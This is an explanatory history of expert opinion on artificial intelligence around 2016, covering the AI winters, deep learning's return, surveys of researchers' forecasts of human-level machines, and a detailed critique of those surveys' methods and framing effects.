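# What scientists and the public thought of artificial intelligence and its prospects in the 2010s

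## What had AI achieved by 2016, and what did people mean by its future?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do with their minds, such as recognising a face, following a sentence or planning a route. Progress was fast in the 2010s, and researchers, government advisers, economists and the general public disagreed about whether machines would ever match people at everything, how soon that might happen, and whether anyone should want it. The years around 2016 are the best documented because several surveys and expert reports date from then. Understanding them requires some history, since most researchers in 2016 knew that researchers in their field had made large promises before and broken them.

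### Early promises and the AI winters

The field began with general intelligence as its aim. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for ten people to spend two months of 1956 on the subject at Dartmouth College. They started from the conjecture that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence once it was described precisely enough. They wanted machines to use language, form abstract concepts and improve themselves, and hoped for a significant advance on at least one of these aims in a single summer. They thought the main obstacle was their inability to write good programs, not a lack of computing power, though computing power later contributed a great deal to the revival of the 2010s.

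Bolder forecasts followed. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes a lecture by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the Dartmouth participants, who expected machines to handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future". In the same lecture, they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for IBM's Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov, in 1997, according to a White House report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially" solved within a generation.

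Some of the best-known examples of early hype are weaker than they look. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, tracked down the original sources. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs in which they had a comparative advantage. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and his denial is believable because the article contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser still concluded that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real.

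The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), from Britain, was the bluntest expression of the disappointment with AI in the early 1970s. James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, mainly blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as a problem gets larger. If every step offers ten choices, looking ten steps ahead means considering ten billion sequences. He found that programs succeeded when their makers included detailed knowledge of one problem, but did poorly when they aimed at generality. The British government then stopped funding AI at all but two universities, and the American defence research agency DARPA also cut its spending.

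People in the field call such a slump an "AI winter", though the severity of this one is disputed. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the winter of the 1970s never happened. By Haigh's figures, membership of the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. The slump and this growth can both be real, since a few large laboratories may lose their grants while a young subject keeps spreading through the universities.

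Nobody disputes the second slump. In the 1980s companies bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. The most famous configured orders for the computer maker DEC, which credited it and a related system with saving more than $40 million a year. But the rules needed constant upkeep, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few customers could afford that, and the market collapsed. By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in print less than a third as often as at its peak.

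The lesson researchers took from the AI winters matters more for understanding the opinions of 2016 than the winters' exact dates. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, and even the boom of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial tools. Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that general AI had become "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most of the field, which worked on specific scientific and engineering problems instead.

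### What deep learning is, and why it came back

Deep learning is a way of getting a program to learn a task from examples, so that nobody has to write out the rules. It uses a neural network, a large collection of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells and arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results along with a constant. It then applies a simple non-linear step. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, a typical unit's output is

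max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The "max" turns every negative sum into zero, and it matters more than it seems to. Without some such step each layer does nothing but multiply and add, and any stack of layers collapses mathematically into one. The perceptrons of the 1950s and 1960s had this defect. They could not learn even to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on, as JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) explains. (JASON is a group of scientists that advises the American government, here the Defense Department.)

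In a network that names what a photograph shows, for example, the first layer holds the pixels and the last has one unit for each possible label. During training, the network predicts the label of a picture that a person has already labelled. The training program measures the error, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts every weight slightly. It repeats this many times across a very large number of pictures. Engineers then test the network on pictures not used in training, because a network that had only memorised its examples would be useless.

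Researchers had all of these parts by the 1980s. According to JASON, for another twenty years they lacked large sets of labelled examples and hardware fast enough to train on them. The internet helped to supply the examples, and graphics processors (GPUs) provided the speed. GPUs were designed to draw images, but they suit the arithmetic of a neural network because they do many small calculations at once.

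In the meantime, most of the field had rejected the method. Haigh notes that a leading 1983 textbook dismissed it in two sentences, and that those who kept working on it used other names, such as "pattern recognition". The field had changed its mind only recently. When Müller and Bostrom asked experts in 2012 and 2013 which approaches would contribute most to human-level machines, about 40 percent chose neural networks, fewer than chose cognitive science.

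### The results people were reacting to

In February 2011 IBM's Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of its most successful contestants ever. Viewers saw a machine handle puns and general knowledge in ordinary English. Watson owed little to deep learning. AI100's *A Short History of AI* attributes the win largely to an efficient way of organising, indexing and retrieving a large amount of stored information.

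In 2012, a deep network called AlexNet, trained on GPUs, changed researchers' minds by winning a contest called ImageNet. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's top five guesses. Accuracy rose from 72 to 85 percent, according to KDnuggets' *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Other groups took up the method, and scores kept improving. By the National Science and Technology Council's figures, the best error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people.

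That comparison covers only the ImageNet contest and one way of counting mistakes. The Council added that many image-labelling networks would label an image as an object with high confidence when any person would see only random noise. But speech recognition had improved too. Google's speech group told JASON that its error rate on single words had dropped from 23 to 8 percent between 2013 and 2015.

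In February 2015 DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought the year before, published a system that taught itself to play Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. It combined a deep network with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and strengthens those that lead to reward. Using the same design and settings for all 49 games, the system came close to or beat a professional human tester on more than half of them. DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game, but it was unusual for a single method to work on so many different tasks, and this made it a little easier to describe AI as "general".

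Then, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Go has far too many possible positions for the kind of brute search that had won at chess. A 1997 *New York Times* article had predicted that a computer able to beat a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. JASON's scientists did not draw that conclusion from AlphaGo's win. They wrote that AlphaGo combined deep networks with reinforcement learning and a massively parallel search through possible moves, and involved no breakthrough in general machine cognition. They thought Go, like chess, showed that a special-purpose machine can succeed at a task that seems to demand human understanding. The experts' standard for "real" intelligence had therefore moved, and much of the argument about AI in 2016 was over whether they were right to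 move it.

### Narrow AI, general AI and beyond

All these systems were **narrow AI**, meaning each was built for one task or a small family of tasks. AlphaGo could not play chess or explain its moves. AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of a Stanford study planned to run for a century, described the technologies of the day as "highly tailored to particular tasks", each requiring years of specialised research.

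**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. None existed in 2016, but the disputed *Life* quotation gives a good imaginary example, a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke. AGI was also the name of a small research movement that aimed directly at building such a machine.

People who ran surveys needed a precise definition of **human-level AI**, and they defined it by the work a machine could do. For Müller and Bostrom, "high-level machine intelligence" was one that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". A machine would qualify if it could do most jobs, such as accounting, nursing and translation, as well as the average person in each, even if it never matched the best. Müller and Bostrom later wondered whether they should have specified what "most"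 meant. A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers used the same label for a much stricter test, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates predicted in the two surveys are therefore for different levels of ability.

**Superintelligence** is an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. A machine that outdid the best physicists, novelists and diplomats at their own work would qualify, but AlphaGo does not because it excels only at Go.

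An **intelligence explosion** is one way superintelligence might arrive. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good described how people could build a machine able to design a better machine, whose successors would then do the same. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to around 1994. The National Science and Technology Council described the idea but doubted that such an explosion was likely, or even possible. Machine intelligence might equally well keep improving gradually after it passes the human level.

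### Whose opinion, and where to find it

"Mainstream opinion" about AI in the 2010s means, first, what most published AI researchers thought. The most direct record is questionnaires. The two main ones are Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 poll, answered by 170 of the 549 people asked, and the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, answered by 352. They are especially useful because they show how widely the answers varied.

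The other main source is scientific panels, which publish what their members can agree to sign. The AI100 panel of seventeen experts started work in the autumn of 2015 and published its report in September 2016. The White House council reported in October, and JASON followed in January 2017. All three thought general AI was a distant prospect. They were not independent sources, though, because JASON supported its view by quoting AI100's conclusion at length, and the White House report referred readers to AI100 for the history of the field. AI100 also covered only life in a typical North American city up to 2030, so its report is weak evidence of what its members expected for 2060.

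Economists mostly wrote about jobs and wages, in essays, estimates and official analyses. The President's Council of Economic Advisers, for example, expected automation to hit lower-paid work hardest. The public's views are harder to find. AI100 and JASON both gave opinions about what ordinary people believed, and both pointed to films as a source of exaggerated fears, but these opinions are evidence of what scientists thought. Opinion polls are the source for the public's own views, and newspaper archives show what people had been reading.

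## When did AI researchers expect human-level machines?

Polls on this question go back to 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists estimated how long it would take to build a computing system as intelligent as an adult human. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published their answers the following year. According to *Michie Survey*, by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research project that collects AI forecasts, the answers were split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. The median was 50 years, and Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost every later poll gave a shorter estimate. So by 1972, ordinary researchers were much more cautious than the public promises of the field's founders suggest.

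In 2006 a conference at Dartmouth, AI@50, marked fifty years since the field began there. Participants voted on the earliest that machines could simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 votes, 41 percent were for "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent for "never", according to tallies later published by Müller and Bostrom. No other poll described here had such sceptical results, but "every other aspect" is a very high bar. In a vote the same day on when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, only 21 percent chose "never".

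The next two polls surveyed more sympathetic groups. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported the views of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference. The group gave even odds of a machine passing for a person in conversation by 2040, and of one doing Nobel-quality science by 2045. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported 35 responses from a January 2011 conference on machine intelligence. The median date for an even chance of human-level machines was 2050. In a blog post, *When will we get our robot overlords?* (Anders3, 2011), Anders Sandberg admitted that a small study of a self-selected group "doesn't prove anything in particular".

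### The 2012–13 poll

Müller and Bostrom cast a wider net. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent a short online questionnaire to four groups:

| Group | Asked | Replied |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 |
| Participants in two AGI meetings at Oxford in 2012 | 111 | 72 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 |
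| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 |

Müller and Bostrom used the looser of the two meanings of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a machine that matches a typical person in most professions. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, then asked them for the years by which the probability of such a machine would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

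Among respondents who named a year, the pooled medians were 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for an even chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. The averages were much later, at 2036, 2081 and 2183. Respondents could choose dates centuries away but none before 2012, and a few very distant dates can make an average decades later. The median is therefore a better guide to the typical respondent, though it doesn't show how far some answers were from it.

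Even the median of 2040 is probably too early to represent mainstream opinion. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from participants in the AGI meetings, whose enthusiasm most AI researchers did not share. The most-cited authors gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2050.

Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions soon after HLMI existed. The median estimates for such superintelligence were 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within thirty.

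### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reported the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21 percent) replied. They answered in May and June 2016, within months of AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. Most worked in universities, and many were helping to produce the advances then being debated. Their median career length was six years, so a typical respondent had entered the field at about the time deep learning was coming back.

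Respondents also had to consider a harder target, since HLMI now meant unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

The headline dates come from a calculation that affects how to read them. Every respondent gave three points on a curve, either the years in which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent or the probabilities at three fixed dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points, using a standard family of curves called gamma distributions. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI arriving within t years, the group's forecast is the average over all n respondents:

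F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

This average reached 10 percent after nine years and 50 percent after 45, or in 2025 and 2061. A confident minority can produce an early date on its own. If one researcher in five gave even odds of HLMI by 2025 and the other four gave it no chance, the average would still be 10 percent. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) has fuller results, including the medians for people who had to name a year, which were 15 years for a 10 percent chance and 40 years for a 50 percent chance.

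Some respondents answered questions about jobs instead. They first estimated when machines would be able to do the work of truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Finally, they estimated when "full automation of labour" would be possible, meaning that people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. On average they gave this a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a 50 percent chance within 122 years, or by 2138.

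The two forecasts cannot both be right. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation too. On these definitions, full automation cannot come later than HLMI, yet researchers put it 77 years later. The wording and order of the questions evidently had a large effect, and it is hard to tell which answer was closer to what researchers believed. Since "around 2060" is the figure for only one question, a fairer though vaguer summary is that this group expected human-level machines some time after the middle of the century, and perhaps well into the next.

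There is little sign that the successes of deep learning brought the expected date closer. The most-cited authors surveyed in 2013 gave even odds of human-level machines by 2050. Three years later, the plain median for the most similar question was 2057. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, found the later date surprising given the recent progress, but noted that the later survey's stricter definition might explain it. Toby Walsh's 2017 survey of AI and robotics researchers produced similar dates, so the result was not limited to machine learning researchers.

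About two thirds of respondents thought that machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and only about a tenth thought the reverse. But the respondents did not infer from this that human-level machines were near.

Respondents were also doubtful about an intelligence explosion. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI (the same as in the earlier poll) and a 50 percent chance within thirty years. Grace and colleagues also presented the argument behind the idea, which is that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Half of respondents thought this argument unlikely to be broadly correct, 29 percent thought it likely, and the rest gave it about even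 odds.

### Which tasks and jobs would go first

Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 milestones, mostly narrow tasks with a stated standard of success. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, get a machine to do it within a year. Each respondent considered four randomly chosen tasks, so each forecast comes from a few dozen people at most. The table shows some of these tasks and three of the occupations.

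| What a machine would have to do | Type | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Task | 2020 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Task | 2022 |
| Translate most texts about as well as a fluent amateur | Task | 2024 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades | Task | 2026 |
| Drive a truck | Job | 2027 |
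| Work as a retail salesperson | Job | 2031 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | Task | 2049 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | Task | 2050 |
| Work as a surgeon | Job | 2053 |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals | Task | 2059 |

Researchers expected machines to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, even though they thought human-level machines were much further away. They expected another nine to take between ten and eighteen years. They gave only writing a bestseller, the Putnam competition and mathematical research more than twenty years, and all three require long stretches of original writing or reasoning. They expected machines to do mathematical research only about two years before machines could do everything.

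Among nearer milestones, researchers expected machines to fold laundry four years before they could write a decent school essay. They did not give even odds until 2024 for a program that could write simple sorting code from a specification and a few examples. They expected it to take nearly eighteen years for a machine to beat the best Go players after practising on no more games than those players had. According to the question they were asked, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. These researchers saw learning from little experience as a separate problem that AlphaGo had not solved.

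The rows for tasks and jobs are not strictly comparable, because they come from different sets of questions. AI Impacts warned readers not to conclude from the dates that AI research was harder than mathematics research, since "math research" was a narrow task in the survey and "AI researcher" was a whole occupation. Respondents still expected their own occupation to last. Among those asked to name a year, the median estimate for a 50% chance that machines could do the job was 50 years away for AI researchers and 30 for surgeons. Oddly, 50 years is longer than the 40 they gave for machines that could do every task.

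### The gap between Asia and North America

Where respondents had taken their first degree predicted their forecasts, but their seniority and citation counts did not. On average, those who had studied in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. For the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

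Grace and colleagues inferred country of origin from where respondents took their first degree. Many of those they counted as Asian had since moved elsewhere to study or work, so differences between current workplaces cannot fully explain the gap in forecasts. After adjusting for gender, seniority, citations and the form of the question, they found that North Americans still expected human-level machines to take nearly three times as long as Asians did, with Europeans in between.

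The gap between Asian and North American respondents varied widely with what they were forecasting. For truck driving, the two forecasts were nearly the same, at 10.2 and 10.6 years. The gap was about ten years for surgeons and 64 years for full automation of labour. The two groups may therefore have viewed the state of self-driving vehicles similarly and differed mainly over distant prospects, where there was less evidence to constrain their forecasts. Retail sales is an exception, since Asian respondents expected automation in 10 years and North Americans in 20. Grace and colleagues did not explain the gap, and with 68 Asian and 64 North American respondents, they had few people to divide into smaller groups.

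Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues found this pattern again in a 2019 survey of the same two conferences, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Researchers with first degrees from Asia gave timelines about half as long as those of researchers with first degrees from North America. The team cautioned that this result would not survive a standard correction for testing many possible explanations at once, but its agreement with the earlier survey still strengthens the evidence.

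### Opinion at the end of the decade

For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached people at random at three conferences in the summer of 2018. Two of these, ICML and IJCAI, were large mainstream events in Stockholm. The third, in Prague, was a joint meeting on human-level AI that included the annual AGI conference. They collected 406 email addresses and got 164 complete replies, 45 of them from attendees of the Prague meeting.

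One survey asked what share of human tasks AI could do at or above the level of a typical person, without using terms such as "AGI". It defined "human tasks" as everything people were currently paid to do. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5 percent of these tasks, and expected the figure to reach 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten.

For larger shares, Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguished between a collection of narrow systems, each doing its own job, and a single "broadly capable" system that could do all the jobs. The median estimates of how long it would take to reach a 50% chance were as follows.

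| Share of paid human tasks | Many narrow systems together | One broadly capable system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10 years | not asked |
| 90 percent | 25 years | 32.5 years |
| 99 percent | 50 years | 50 years |

Raising the threshold from 90 to 99 percent of tasks lengthened the expected wait more than requiring one system instead of many. Researchers apparently saw the last few kinds of work as the main obstacle, which helps explain why a survey about "most professions" could produce a date of 2040 and one about "every task" a date of 2061. The surveys also differed in their respondents and questions, so this can't be the full explanation. Respondents at the Prague meeting gave earlier dates than the others and were more certain of them.

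The 2019 survey is the better test of whether opinion had changed. Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 editions of the two conferences that Grace and colleagues had used, and based the forecasts on 296 replies. They defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that could collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. As a group, the respondents gave such machines a 50 percent chance of existing by 2060. Zhang and colleagues also recalculated the 2016 result by their own method and got 2058.

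The forecast date was the same, but the 2019 definition was easier to meet. It left out up to a tenth of tasks, used the median worker as the standard and did not require machines to be cheaper. This suggests that researchers had become slightly more cautious, unless they were paying little attention to the definition.

Zhang and colleagues could partly check this, because they had also written to all 352 people who answered in 2016. They matched 49 of them to their earlier answers and gave them the original, stricter definition again. In 2016 this group had forecast a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2062, and it now forecast the same chance by 2076. The shift was not statistically significant, and with so few people it could easily be chance. But the comparison is evidence against the idea that this group had brought its forecasts sharply forward after three more years of fast progress.

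Of the 18 task milestones that appeared in both surveys, researchers in 2019 expected 13 sooner than researchers had in 2016. By the newer method of calculation, the forecast date for a machine-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. They expected machines to equal the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition about 29 years earlier than before, and to prove publishable theorems about 12 years earlier. The real change may have been larger, because researchers were asked in 2016 whether a laboratory could do the task, but in 2019 whether one would do it and make it public. Zhang and colleagues thought the new date for the bestseller might reflect recent advances in language processing from transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models.

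By the end of 2019, researchers expected machines to write bestsellers a generation sooner than their colleagues had expected in 2016, but their forecast date for human-level machines had not changed. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between individuals' forecasts for milestones and their forecasts for human-level intelligence. Researchers do not seem to have based their views of general intelligence on their views of particular tasks.

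### Where the surveys agree

Apart from the vote at Dartmouth in 2006, few people answered "never" in the surveys that allowed it. In 2012–13, only seven of 170 respondents said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 50 percent, though 28 said it would never reach 90 percent. In 2018, 15 of 164 gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted as "never". Most researchers who answered these surveys thought that people could eventually build human-level AI.

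Few AI researchers thought human-level machines were close. In 2016, respondents' median estimate of the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 1 percent within ten years and 10 percent within twenty. In 2018, the median respondent thought it would take 30 years to reach even a 10 percent chance of a single system that could do 99 percent of paid tasks. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list since extended to 2023, gives median dates for a 50 percent chance of human-level machines that range from 2035 to 2074.

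Individual answers varied widely around these medians. The dates given for even odds in 2012–13 had a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 153 years. In 2018 respondents disagreed even about the near future, with estimates of the share of tasks that AI could do spanning the whole possible range. Researchers seem to have been largely unaware of this disagreement. In 2016 more than half of those asked guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

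## How far can the surveys of researchers be trusted?

The 2016 survey took respondents about twelve minutes and asked them to predict when various events would happen, many of them decades away. If small changes to a question change the answers a lot, the answers can't reflect a settled opinion. Grace and colleagues deliberately included such changes in the survey, and two of them had large effects.

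### Tasks and occupations

The larger effect is a 77-year gap between two forecasts. Researchers expected machines to be able to do every task in 45 years, but every occupation only in 122 years, although full automation of occupations should, if anything, come first. No individual respondent was inconsistent, because different people answered the two questions. But the questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have given roughly the same date.

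AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows differences between the two questions that may have affected the answers. People asked about tasks read a definition and gave three answers. People asked about occupations first estimated when particular jobs would be automated, ending with one they had picked as among the last to go, and then estimated when full automation would come. The median answer for the job they had picked was 100 years. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

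Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found the gap again when they put both questions to researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The forecasts were 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. They do not know the cause. Besides the order of the questions and the missing assumption, they suggest that some people may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Others may have forecast when machines would be adopted, although they were asked to consider only feasibility. The missing assumption seems unlikely to explain much, since it would move forecasts by decades only if respondents thought a long collapse of science quite probable.

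In 2017 Scott Alexander wondered on his blog, Slate Star Codex, whether AI researchers expected their own job to outlast others because they knew its difficulties in detail and imagined other people's work only vaguely. If so, the later date for full automation might be the more considered one, since those respondents had thought about particular jobs. But they may also have stayed close to a number they had just written down, because someone who has predicted that one job will take 100 years to automate can hardly predict that all jobs will take 40.

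### Years and probabilities

Grace and colleagues also asked for forecasts in two forms. Half of the respondents gave years for set probabilities (the fixed-probability form), and half gave probabilities for set years (the fixed-years form). Someone with a definite view should produce the same probability curve either way.

For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the strict sense, which covers every task, the median answer for when the chance would reach 50 percent was 40 years, but the median answer for the chance within 40 years was 30 percent. These answers can be compared directly only because, according to AI Impacts, a typing error put 40 years into the second question where the others had 50.

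| Event | Median years until a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance | Median chance by set dates |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 15, 40 and 100 years | 1 percent in 10 years, 10 percent in 20, 30 percent in 40 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 50, 90 and 200 years | 0 percent in 10 years, 0.01 percent in 20, 3 percent in 50 |

Because the two wording effects add up, respondents' typical view of the next half-century ranged from "more likely than not" to "3 percent", depending on which of the four versions they got.

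Narrower questions showed the same pattern. People asked to name a year gave AI even odds of writing a good school essay within seven years, but people asked for probabilities gave it only a 25 percent chance within ten. For beating the best Go players with no more practice than those players had, the first group gave even odds within 8.5 years, and the second gave a 25 percent chance within twenty. Truck driving was an exception, with both groups giving even odds within ten years. Transcribing noisy speech was another, with the people asked for probabilities being more optimistic.

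Zhang and colleagues found the effect again in 2019, when the fixed-probability form produced timelines 57 percent shorter. In 2023 the two forms gave 17 and 34 years for HLMI. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues reasonably gave them equal weight, but this makes the headline date a compromise between two conflicting sets of answers.

### How the headline date was calculated

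To combine the two forms, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers. Such a curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability that the event has happened by year t is

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k)θᵏ)] ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹e^(−x/θ) dx,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve approach 100 percent in the end. If a person gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for years t₁, t₂ and t₃, the computer looked for the k and θ that made

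(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

as small as possible. Two adjustable numbers cannot usually match three points exactly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found some bad distortions. One respondent had given a 90 percent chance by 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. More than 15 percent of the fits looked extremely poor. But when Adamczewski used curves that passed through all three points, the group's forecast hardly changed.

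The next step, averaging the curves, matters much more. Suppose there are only two respondents, Ann and Ben. Ann gives human-level machines a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance within 1.5, 10 and 33 years. Ben's answers are 14, 90 and 299 years. Both sets fit a gamma curve with k = 1, which can be written

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m),

where m is the year of the person's 50 percent chance, 10 for Ann and 90 for Ben. The median of their two answers is halfway between, at 50 years. The averaged curve looks like this:

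| Years from now | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 29% |
| 25 | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| 50 | 97% | 32% | 64% |
| 90 | 99.8% | 50% | 75% |

The average reaches 50 percent after 25 years, half the median answer. By then Ann is fairly sure that the machines exist, and her curve supplies 41 of the 50 points. If instead Ben were almost certain of a date near 90 years and Ann very unsure of hers, the average would cross 50 percent close to Ben's date. Averaging curves therefore gives confident people extra influence, whether or not they have good reason to be confident.

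This is why different sources give different dates for the same 2016 survey:

| Date of a 50 percent chance | How it arises |
|---|---|
| 2056 | The median answer of 40 years, counted from 2016 |
| 2057 | The same 40 years, apparently counted from 2017, when AI Impacts first published the figure |
| 2058 | Zhang and colleagues' recalculation, which takes the median k and the median θ |
| 2061 | The averaged curve's 45 years, counted from 2016 |
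| 2062 | The same 45 years, counted from 2017 by Slate Star Codex |

The first two dates also leave out everyone who answered in the fixed-years form. None of the five dates is a mistake, and they happen to be close together. The choice of method can matter more for other data. Adamczewski pooled the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations and took the median of the curves at each date. This gave an even chance by 2073, 26 years later than the published date for tasks alone. Part of that difference comes from pooling the two questions, and Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was better than the average.

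Readers have mostly ignored one of the two questions about human-level machines. Adamczewski checked twenty works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for such machines. Six of the seven gave only the earlier date, from the question about tasks, and one gave both dates.

### Who answered, and who did not

The makeup of the sample did the most harm in the 2012–13 poll. Müller and Bostrom drew two of their four groups from meetings they had organised or hosted, and those two groups had the highest response rates. The rate was 65 percent among people at the AGI meetings, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and 49 percent among those at the philosophy conference. It was 29 percent among the most-cited authors and 10 percent among the Greek researchers. The 170 replies came from fewer than 170 people, because anyone who belonged to two groups got one questionnaire but was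 counted twice.

The median dates for an even chance of human-level machines (in that poll's looser sense) were 2040 for the AGI participants, 2048 for the philosophy conference and 2050 for the other two groups. The pooled median was 2040, the same as for the AGI participants. The groups differed more on superintelligence, and the pooled figure of a 75 percent chance within thirty years of human-level machines obscures this. The AGI participants put the chance at 90 percent and the most-cited authors put it at 50 percent.

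Some people refused on principle to take part, including Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, who told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". If many sceptics felt the same way, the published dates are too early. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents by personal email and got three more replies. Two gave dates earlier than the median for their group and one gave a later date, but three replies are too few to show whether non-respondents differed from respondents.

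The 2016 survey had a more representative sample but a response rate of only 21 percent. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 406 respondents (more than the 352 in their headline count) and 399 people who had not replied. The two groups were similar in where they had studied but in little else, though Grace and colleagues called the differences small. Women made up 10 percent of non-respondents and 5.4 percent of respondents. Non-respondents also had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and had spent longer in the field (11.1 years against 8.6), so the survey under-represents senior researchers.

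Any difference in citations or seniority between respondents and non-respondents probably had little effect on the forecasts, since neither predicted the date a person gave. Region of study did predict it, but similar shares of respondents and non-respondents came from each region. Public records can't show whether people with strong views about the future of AI were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving the subject out of the invitation and offering payment.

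Surveying only machine learning researchers seems to have made little difference. Their median date, 2057, was close to those in Walsh's survey, which were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. When Grace and colleagues expanded the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, researchers from the original two held very similar opinions to the whole sample.

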